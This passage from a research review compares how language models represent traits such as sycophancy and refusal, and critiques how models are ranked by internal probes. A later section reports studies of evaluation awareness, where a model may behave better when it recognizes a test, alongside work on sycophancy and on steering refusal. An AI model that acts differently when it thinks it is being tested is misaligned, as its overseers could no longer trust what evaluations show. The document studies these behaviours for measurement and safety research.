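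The table shows the ten directions. Its cosines measure how similar the lists from step 3 are between pairs of models, averaged over the six pairs without Gemma and the four pairs with it. The AUROC measures how well a classifier trained on the source models separates positive from negative prompts in the held-out model.

| Direction | Positive / negative prompts | Cosine without Gemma | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, other four held out | AUROC, Gemma held out |
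|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful / harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Math | Math problems / other exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | Science / non-science questions | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factual | Exam / opinion questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic / non-sycophantic examples | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments / news | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
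| Sentiment | Positive / negative reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | Angry / joyful texts | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | Biased / unbiased examples | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Race bias | Biased / unbiased examples | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Sycophancy is the only clear character trait in the list. Refusal, toxicity and the two biases could be dispositions of a model, but here the directions come from the prompts a model reads. The toxicity direction, for example, separates toxic comments from news and doesn't measure how toxic the model's own answers are. The sycophancy direction may not measure the model's own behavior either, because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model answers.

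Kim and Han chose the layer in each model whose directions agreed best with those of the other model families. This favors high cosines, and it uses labeled prompts from the held-out model, which the method is otherwise meant not to need. The effect on detection is small, since using the layer at five-eighths of each model's depth gave about the same average AUROC.

### What the classification and steering results establish

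In a harder test, a classifier had to identify which of the ten directions a positive prompt belonged to. Its accuracy averaged 83% when the held-out model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, but fell to 16% when it was Gemma. Guessing would give 10%.

The 83% partly reflects how different the benchmarks are, since math word problems and toxic comments are easy to tell apart by topic and format. The classifier often confused the two bias directions, which share a benchmark. With Mistral held out, it recognized every gender-bias prompt but only 1% of the race-bias prompts. The result is good evidence that the four model families arrange kinds of text similarly, but weaker evidence about their character.

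Kim and Han report steering results only for Mistral, with the other four models as sources. They added a unit-length direction multiplied by factors from −5 to +5, and compared the rebuilt direction with Mistral's own and with a random one. Each pair of numbers below gives the results at −5 and +5.

| Measure | Unsteered | Rebuilt direction | Mistral's own | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 0.81 | 0.64, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.79, 0.82 |
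| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.47 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 0.86 | 0.54, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.66 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.40, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.68 |
| Anger minus joy | −0.51 | −0.73, −0.20 | −0.87, 0.30 | −0.51, −0.63 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of 0.46 in the refusal rate on XSTest, is the difference between steering against refusal and steering toward it. The rise over the unsteered model is 0.14. On JailbreakBench, the rebuilt direction raised the rate by 0.32 over the unsteered model, but the random direction raised it by 0.14, so some of that effect isn't specific to refusal. The refusal rate is the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe, so it includes harmless answers that aren't refusals.

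Even so, steering along the rebuilt direction moved all five measures the intended way, and its effect was far larger than the random direction's on four of them, counting both ends of the range. For sentiment and emotion, it had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own direction. Steering along the bias directions had no consistent effect. Strong steering in any direction, even a random one, ruined Mistral's math. Kim and Han did not steer sycophancy, the one clear character trait, so the detection result is the only evidence for it.

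Gemma's poor match may have a technical cause. Kim and Han use plain differences of means, which worked poorly as probes in the later Gemma model that Sadeghi and Becker tested. Low cosine similarities with Gemma therefore don't necessarily mean that it lacks the same concepts.

### Comparing whole similarity tables

The traits themselves can serve as the reference items. The researcher extracts directions for the same list of traits from each model, calculates the similarity between every pair of traits within a model, and writes the results in a square table. With 100 traits, both models' tables are the same size and cover 4,950 different pairs. The correlation between the two tables' entries is the Mantel statistic, and neuroscientists call the general approach representational similarity analysis. Murphy and Brostow compared word directions in a similar way in one of their tests of the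 convergence hypothesis.

Each trait appears in 99 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence that the two tables match. Instead, the researcher shuffles the trait labels in one table many times and checks how often the shuffled table matches the other at least as closely as the original does.

### Roles in three models

*The Assistant Axis* compared models using a list of 275 roles, such as analyst, bard and ghost. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each played the roles. For each role, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the answers that a judge rated as sufficiently in role, which gave one vector per role. They then calculated the principal components of each model's role vectors, the directions along which its roles differ most.

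A component exists only in its own model's space, so the researchers described each component by its cosine with each role vector and then correlated these lists of cosines between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles close to the usual assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The second runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as bartender to systematic ones such as theorist.

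Beckmann and Butlin (2026) conclude in *Where is the Mind?* that the later components can be model-specific. They also point out that 4 components account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Gemma may still distinguish swarms from teenagers. Principal components are ordered by variance, so a distinction that ranks second in Qwen could rank fifth in Gemma or be spread over several components. Comparing the full tables of role similarities would avoid that problem.

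The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits and found a similar first component, with conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other. So there is fairly strong evidence for one common axis that measures how much a model is behaving like an assistant, but the evidence for finer distinctions of character is weaker.

### A table from human ratings

A similarity table can also come from human ratings. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits are similar in this table if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

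For the second table, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions about everyday situations while playing characters from the quiz. One system prompt named Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* and described him as cunning. Geng and colleagues used difference of means to extract a direction for each scale, including only answers that a judge had rated as clearly expressing one end of the scale. They then correlated every pair of directions across the model's 3,584 coordinates.

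The two tables covered 385 traits and had a correlation of 0.765. None of 10,000 shuffled versions had a correlation close to that. The correlation was still 0.708 without pairs of near-synonyms, which would match in almost any system trained on language. The median correlation between a trait's rows in the two tables was 0.80. Traits with clear behavioral signs, such as empath to psychopath, matched well, while scales such as Coke to Pepsi matched poorly.

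The main figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what the model learned by itself. Geng and colleagues chose the characters for each prompt using human ratings of those characters, so traits that people associate will often share characters, and their directions will partly reflect the same role-playing. On the 220 traits that worked with every kind of prompt, the correlation was 0.775 when the prompt included both the character and the trait, and 0.635, still far above chance, when it included only the trait.

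The directions also worked on text that Qwen had not written. The researchers ran the model on quotations from 256 characters not used in the extraction and compared the resulting profiles with the human ratings. The median correlation across all 385 traits was 0.33. Some of the mismatches came from characters who talk differently from how they act, such as Little John, who is a warm companion but speaks bluntly.

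Geng and colleagues expect other models to converge on the same structure, but they tested only one model, Qwen. A second model's table could also correlate at 0.765 with the human table and still be quite different from Qwen's, since two tables that each correlate at 0.765 with a third can correlate with each other at as little as 0.17. Testing whether two models arrange traits alike requires comparing them directly.

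### How the choice of reference items changes the result

Comparing models by their similarity to reference items can only show differences that the items cover. Suppose two models share coordinates, and their sycophancy directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). With reference items at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the lists of similarities are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0). These lists are proportional, so their cosine is 1. Without any change to the sycophancy directions, adding an item at (0, 0, 1) lowers the cosine to 0.6, and then including ten copies of the first item instead of one raises it to 0.92.

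Kim and Han varied the number of reference prompts from 75 to 600, and accuracy with Mistral held out stayed between 83.2% and 84.3%. But they always drew the prompts from the same 15 benchmarks. Several of those, including the sources of the math and toxicity examples, also supplied prompts for the ten directions, though no prompt appeared in both sets. The experiment shows that the number of items matters little if they cover the relevant differences. A pool of recipes and weather reports might do much worse. For sycophancy, it would make sense to include ordinary requests for feedback, where a model could flatter the user.

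Moschella and colleagues found that random words did about as well as words chosen to be far apart or near the centers of clusters, but that result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) tried to match sentences between small language models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B. With random reference sentences and plain cosine similarity, a sentence's closest match in the other model was the same sentence only 0.4% to 10% of the time. The rate rose to between 88% and 96% when they used learned mixtures of sentences as reference items and whitened the activations.

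Both changes seem to matter. In tests on image models, whitening improved accuracy most with learned reference items, and with random ones it often did worse than plain cosine. Plain cosine also doesn't remove each model's offset, which may explain much of the failure between language models.

If a model has to perform the reference roles and traits itself, it may refuse some of them. In Geng and colleagues' study, when the prompt named only the trait, Qwen produced too few clear examples for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales. A comparison of two models can include only the traits that both will perform, and their characters may differ most on the missing ones. The Assistant direction's changes across 31 languages suggest that the language of the prompts also matters.

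### The same table with different characters

Even an ideal set of reference items does not determine the level of a trait. Suppose model A's directions are (1, 0) for sycophancy, (0.8, 0.6) for politeness and (−0.6, 0.8) for bluntness. Sycophancy then has a cosine of 0.8 with politeness and −0.6 with bluntness, and politeness and bluntness have a cosine of 0 with each other.

Model B's activations at this layer are A's plus (5, 0) for every text. Model C's are A's multiplied by 3 at every layer, with the weights adjusted as in the first section. Neither change affects the cosines between trait directions, so all three models have the same similarity table. If the researcher subtracts each model's mean activation, every text also has the same relative representation in all three.

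| | Average neutral answer | Score on sycophancy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 2) | 1 | Flatters a little |
| Model B | (6, 2) | 6 | Flatters far more |
| Model C | (3, 6) | 3 | Same as A |

This assumes that B's later layers turn the first coordinate into flattery the same way A's do. The identical tables are good evidence that sycophancy means the same thing in all three models, so they support a common axis. But they don't determine the axis's zero point, which differs between A and B, or its unit, which differs between A and C.

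Real results have the same limit. The sycophancy directions of Qwen and Mistral had a cosine of 0.88 in Kim and Han's shared coordinates, but this doesn't show which model flatters more. In *The Assistant Axis*, "generous" was among the five traits closest to the default assistant in both Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. This ranking only compares traits within each model, so Gemma could still be the most generous of the three if its other traits were stronger too.

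Some differences in level do remain. Suppose B's extra (5, 0) appears only when B writes its own answers, and both models' activations on the shared reference texts average (0, 0). A compliment at (1, 0) then has a cosine of 0.45 with A's average neutral answer and 0.95 with B's, so B's greater sycophancy is visible. But cosine also depends on the rest of the activation. If B's answers were also more formal and averaged (6, 12), the cosine would be 0.45 in both models and the difference would disappear again.

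## When a ranking of models by internal readout is meaningful

Even if two models have the same trait axis, we may not know how strongly each one has the trait, so ranking them by raw readout can give a completely wrong order.

### Three models in reverse order

Suppose models A, B and C have true trait levels (t) of 1, 2 and 3. Each model's readout is score = k·t + m, but the unit (k) and zero point (m) differ between models.

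| | True level t | Unit k | Zero m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 × 3 − 2 = 1 |

The scores rank A first and C last, the reverse of the true order, even though within each model a rise in the trait always raises the score. Repeating the measurement would give the same wrong order.

A mismatch in either units or zero points is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose three models have trait levels of 1, 2 and 3. If their readouts all start at 0 but rise by 6, 2 and 1 per unit of the trait, the scores are 6, 4 and 3. If the readouts all rise by 1 per unit but start at 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 5, 4 and 3.

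### Which claims need calibration

Some claims about a model's trait hold even if nobody knows k and m, the slope and offset that relate its score to the trait. If one model's score goes from 3 to 5 and then to 9, its trait rose both times, and the second rise was twice the first. This requires only that k is positive and that neither constant changed along the way, but comparing different models requires more.

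| Claim | What it requires, besides a shared axis |
|---|---|
| A became more sycophantic | The same unit and zero in A before and after |
| A's second change was twice its first | The same unit and zero in A throughout |
| A changed more than B | A common unit |
| A is more sycophantic than B | A common unit and zero |
| A is 10 points more sycophantic than B | A common unit and zero, with the size of the unit known in points |
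| A is twice as sycophantic as B | A common unit, and a zero that means no sycophancy at all |

The last claim is the hardest to justify. Suppose two models have scores of 20 and 10, with k = 1 and m = 5 in both. The difference of 10 is correct, but the true levels are 15 and 5, so the first model has three times as much of the trait even though its score is only twice as high.

A ranking can be correct even if the scale is nonlinear, as long as every model has the same scale. If each model's score were the square of its level, the order would be right for all positive levels, although the differences between scores would not match the differences between levels.

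Rough calibration can also be enough to rank models that are far apart. Suppose a researcher knows that k lies between 0.8 and 1.25 in every model, and m between −0.5 and 0.5. The level is t = (score − m) / k, so a score of 3 means a level between 2.0 and 4.4, a score of 5 means 3.6 to 6.9, and a score of 9 means 6.8 to 11.9. The model that scores 9 must have a higher level than the one that scores 3. The range for the model that scores 5 overlaps both of the others, so its rank is uncertain.

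### Qwen and Llama under four methods

Ma and colleagues published scores for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B from two Big Five questionnaires, from judged answers to open questions, and from their own method, PVNI, which places a neutral state between two prompted extremes. Each score cell below gives Qwen's mean first and Llama's second, with standard deviations over ten prompt sets. The last column names the model with the higher mean under each method, in column order.

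| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged open answers | PVNI | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4; 72.5 ± 5.8 | 87.5 ± 3.7; 86.0 ± 3.4 | 82.5 ± 1.1; 96.2 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 0.8; 94.1 ± 0.7 | Qwen, Qwen, Llama, Llama |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2; 62.5 ± 6.9 | 72.9 ± 5.3; 77.7 ± 5.2 | 90.5 ± 2.5; 97.7 ± 1.9 | 87.6 ± 0.7; 86.6 ± 0.5 | Llama, Llama, Llama, Qwen |
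| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5; 57.5 ± 9.8 | 66.7 ± 12.8; 74.0 ± 7.1 | 58.8 ± 15.3; 39.3 ± 4.4 | 42.9 ± 2.5; 51.0 ± 1.3 | Llama, Llama, Qwen, Llama |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9; 77.5 ± 5.1 | 88.5 ± 4.2; 85.4 ± 2.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7; 95.3 ± 0.5 | 93.4 ± 0.7; 95.8 ± 0.4 | Llama, Qwen, Llama, Llama |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1; 42.5 ± 10.4 | 38.5 ± 9.0; 30.6 ± 8.9 | 28.8 ± 2.9; 12.1 ± 3.1 | 36.5 ± 0.8; 32.1 ± 1.1 | Qwen, Qwen, Qwen, Qwen |

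Neuroticism is the only trait on which all four methods rank the models in the same order. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because if a coin toss decided each ranking, all four would match on a given trait one time in eight, and on at least one of five traits about half the time.

Whether a ranking is meaningful also depends on how much each model's scores vary between runs. If the scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the difference between one run of each model has a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²). For neuroticism on the 50-item questionnaire, this is about 21 points, while the means differ by only 2.5, so a single run of each model could easily give the opposite order. In nine of the ten questionnaire comparisons, the means differ by less than the corresponding standard deviation.

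Judged answers and PVNI separate the models more clearly. For openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, both methods rank the models in the same order, with differences of more than twice the combined spread. But both methods used the same judge, and PVNI's scores depend heavily on that judge's ratings of the extremes, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

When Ma and colleagues reworded the instructions but kept the questions the same, all twenty comparisons came out in the same order as in the table, so prompt wording alone doesn't explain the disagreements between methods. More runs would make each average more precise but wouldn't make the methods agree.

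With the paper's third model, Mistral-7B, included, the measures no longer agree even on neuroticism. Both questionnaires rank Qwen first, Llama second and Mistral third, whereas judged answers and PVNI put Mistral second and Llama third. For extraversion, judged answers give the order Qwen, Llama, Mistral, and PVNI gives the reverse. However, Mistral's judged extraversion score varied so much between prompt sets that its place in the judged order is uncertain.

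None of this contradicts Ma and colleagues, who claim that PVNI scores are stable across prompts. Ranking the models by these scores would also assume that the score levels are calibrated across models, which the paper did not set out to show.

### Which state of the model to rank

Even with a calibrated scale, researchers must decide when to measure. The same model can act as a helpful assistant in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next, and its trait levels may differ between the two.

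The order of two models can depend on how they are used, so a ranking has to specify the kind of use it covers. Suppose model A has a sycophancy level of 20 as an assistant and 70 when it plays a character, while model B has 30 and 50. If the models play characters in a tenth of all conversations, the averages are 25 for A and 32 for B. If they do so in half, the averages are 45 for A and 40 for B, and the order reverses.

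A change of character can also change the direction that measures a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, re-extracted trait directions while models played prompted personas. Its abstract reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences corresponded to differences in steering and probe performance. Probes extracted from the default assistant may therefore work less well as a model moves away from that persona.

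In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a mixture of shared and separate structure. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a utility for each task, a number that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

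Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma completed answers to harmful requests and to harmless versions of them, and scored both with the probe. In the default state, the harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When the prompt described an evil character, they scored 1.15 higher. The difference did not reverse for a probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of the conversation. So the same model would get opposite results on a test of whether it favors harmful tasks, depending on its persona.

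The default assistant's probe still predicted other personas' utilities somewhat. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, gave predictions that correlated at +0.24 with that persona's utilities. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did.

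Pairs of these probes had an average cosine of only 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Probes with low cosines can still give similar scores because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. For example, suppose activations have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1. The probes (0.3, 0.954, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.954) have a cosine of 0.09, but their scores correlate at 0.91 because most of the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate.

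Transfer between personas was far from perfect, however. Among the six personas other than the assistant, when a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona under test and at 0.67 with those of the training persona. A ranking that applied one persona's probe to every state could therefore partly measure resemblance to that persona. With the total number of training tasks held at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

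Results were mixed when finetuning, rather than a prompt, changed the character. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe beat the same baseline for all eleven finetuned characters. But transfer between Qwen-3.5-122B and a version finetuned to be sadistic was close to zero, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A probe can fail even between two versions of one model, so researchers can't assume it will work across separately trained models.

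The utilities have no common unit or zero across personas. Multiplying all of a persona's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, can leave the predicted choices unchanged if the choice model is adjusted to match. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardized the scores within each persona before comparing topics. The standardized scores show which topics a persona prefers relative to others, but not which persona likes tasks more overall.

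### Evidence from ten or more models

No published study appears to have ranked ten or more models by an internal readout of a character trait and checked that ranking against the models' behavior. The closest work is on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report how well probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that how well the probes do this improves with model size according to a power law. They did not test whether models with better probes also behaved as if they recognized tests. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of possible contamination with benchmark data, and the paper names only ten models from other families. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing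 the chat template, the formatting around a conversation, substantially changed the result.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added a behavioral test. Eleven models classified 400 prompts as evaluation or deployment, and a probe in each model classified the same prompts. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy of the model's answers |
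|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.515 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.26. With only 11 models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.75 to 0.4, so the data rule out a strong positive relation but not a weak one. The two orders match completely among the Gemma models, but their correlation is −0.6 among the Qwen models. Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the best probe, answered at chance level and gave usable answers to only 60% of the prompts.

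AUROC doesn't depend on a probe's unit or zero point, so differences in scale cannot explain the mismatch. A more likely explanation is that a model can represent a distinction without using it in its answers. Evaluation awareness is an ability, though, so character traits might behave differently.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found a similar separation in sycophancy. The study examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in twelve models from five developers. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's false claim also responded to false statements in general. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts hardly changed.

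Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretraining as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. It was about ten times less sycophantic, yet it still had the shared heads. In two other models, Pandey reduced sycophancy by 46% and 93% with further training, but the probes' AUROC stayed within 0.05 of its original value. The presence of such a signal is therefore a poor basis for ranking models by sycophancy.

These directions may not be a fair test of trait directions. Pandey's sycophancy direction comes from comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, so it may measure whether the model detects an error rather than how readily it agrees. A direction extracted from flattering and honest answers might have changed more.

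*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging correlation of 0.68 between the strength of a behavior and the size of the region of internal states that produces it. The correlation covers all combinations of 18 models and nine behaviors. Measuring a region requires adding many different shifts to a model's internal states and scoring the text it then writes, so it is not a readout that could replace behavioral tests.

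Pooling the behaviors also makes it hard to tell from the correlation whether region size ranks the models correctly. Suppose three models have region sizes of 1, 2 and 3 for one behavior, with strengths of 12, 11 and 10. For a second behavior, their sizes are 11, 12 and 13, with strengths of 22, 21 and 20. The pooled correlation is 0.95, although region size ranks the models in reverse order of strength for both behaviors.

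A ranking by internal readout may not be meaningful even when the models share coordinates. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 finetuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained toward a different trait. On neutral prompts, about half the length of each version's average activation shift came from a drift common to all of them. After that drift was removed, traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. Of six groups of related behaviors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Averages on neutral prompts may miss traits that appear only in certain situations, but many readouts also use neutral prompts.

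### Why use a readout if behavior is available

The argument for ranking models by internal readout is partly that other measures have weaknesses. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and in the 25-model study by Contreras, questionnaire answers barely matched people's ratings of behavior. Readouts can vary less with prompt wording, and they can change before a rare behavior appears in a sample of answers. A ranking also needs less precision than a measurement in points, so rough calibration could be enough to identify the most extreme models.

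The argument against ranking models by internal readout is that each model's unit and zero have to be set from observed behavior, so a readout adds little unless the calibration carries over to new models. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, the calibration carried over to one unseen model but largely failed on another. Pandey found that training can greatly change a behavior while a related internal signal stays almost the same. A readout could therefore miss an improvement from one release to the next, which is a comparison users want to make.

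For separately trained models, the case against ranking by readout is currently stronger. The advantages of readouts are mostly hypothetical, while experiments have already shown problems with units, zeros and transfer. A readout may still be worth recording alongside behavioral tests, since a model that behaves well but has an unusual reading may deserve a closer look.

### A validation test for rankings

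A convincing test would decide how to calculate the readout before anyone sees the behavioral results. It could work like this:

1. Choose the trait, the kind of conversation and the persona that the ranking covers.
2. Calibrate the readout on some model families and rank models from other families.
3. Extract the direction in every model several times, with different prompts and random seeds.
4. Measure behaviors that played no part in extraction or calibration.
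5. Have several judges from different developers rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and have people rate a sample.
6. Compare the two rankings and calculate an interval for each model's rank.

If the ranking covers default behavior, one of the first things to check should be whether the models are in comparable states. Each model's position on its own Assistant Axis could help show this. *The Assistant Axis* recommends calculating the axis as a contrast between the default assistant and other roles, because the largest component of a new model's role vectors may not be the Assistant Axis.

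The choice of behaviors matters because one trait name can cover several. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable representations, and that steering can change one without changing the other. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested probes on five sycophancy datasets in two Llama models. The datasets formed two clusters, and probes worked well within a cluster but poorly across them. Transfer between the clusters improved when the probes used only a few directions along which sycophantic and blunt personas differ.

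If one model agrees too readily with false claims and another praises poor work too much, their order on sycophancy depends on how the researcher weights the two behaviors. A test of sycophancy should therefore report them separately.

Two rankings are more likely to agree by chance when they cover fewer models. Two unrelated orderings of n models match completely with probability 1/n!, where n! is the number of possible orders, so the chance is 1/6 for three models and 1/120 for five. PVNI and judged answers ranked three models in the same order for one trait out of five. If the two methods were unrelated and the traits independent, the probability of at least one such match would be 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%.

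Complete agreement is too strict a standard for a longer list, where two nearly equal models may swap places by chance. A rank correlation is more useful, but it needs many models. A correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 with ten models and about 0.45 to 0.85 with thirty. Six sizes of Qwen provide less evidence than six unrelated models, so researchers should also check whether the result holds when they leave out each family in turn.

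Researchers should then compare the readout with simpler predictors, such as model size, a short questionnaire, and judge scores from a few ordinary answers. Comparing it with a text-embedding model like the one Gilg and colleagues used, given the same answers, can show whether the activations add information beyond the text. For PVNI, the midpoint between the two judged extremes is an especially important baseline because it did about as well as the full method in Qwen.

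To find the rank intervals, the researcher repeatedly resamples the prompts, extractions and judges, and ranks the models again each time. The interval for a model covers the middle 95% of its ranks. For example, two models with scores of 55 and 53 and independent standard errors of 4 would swap places in about 36% of repetitions, so a published table should show them as tied. These intervals include only errors that vary between samples. An offset that raises every score of one model by 5 points does not widen its interval, and only the comparison with behavior can reveal the offset.
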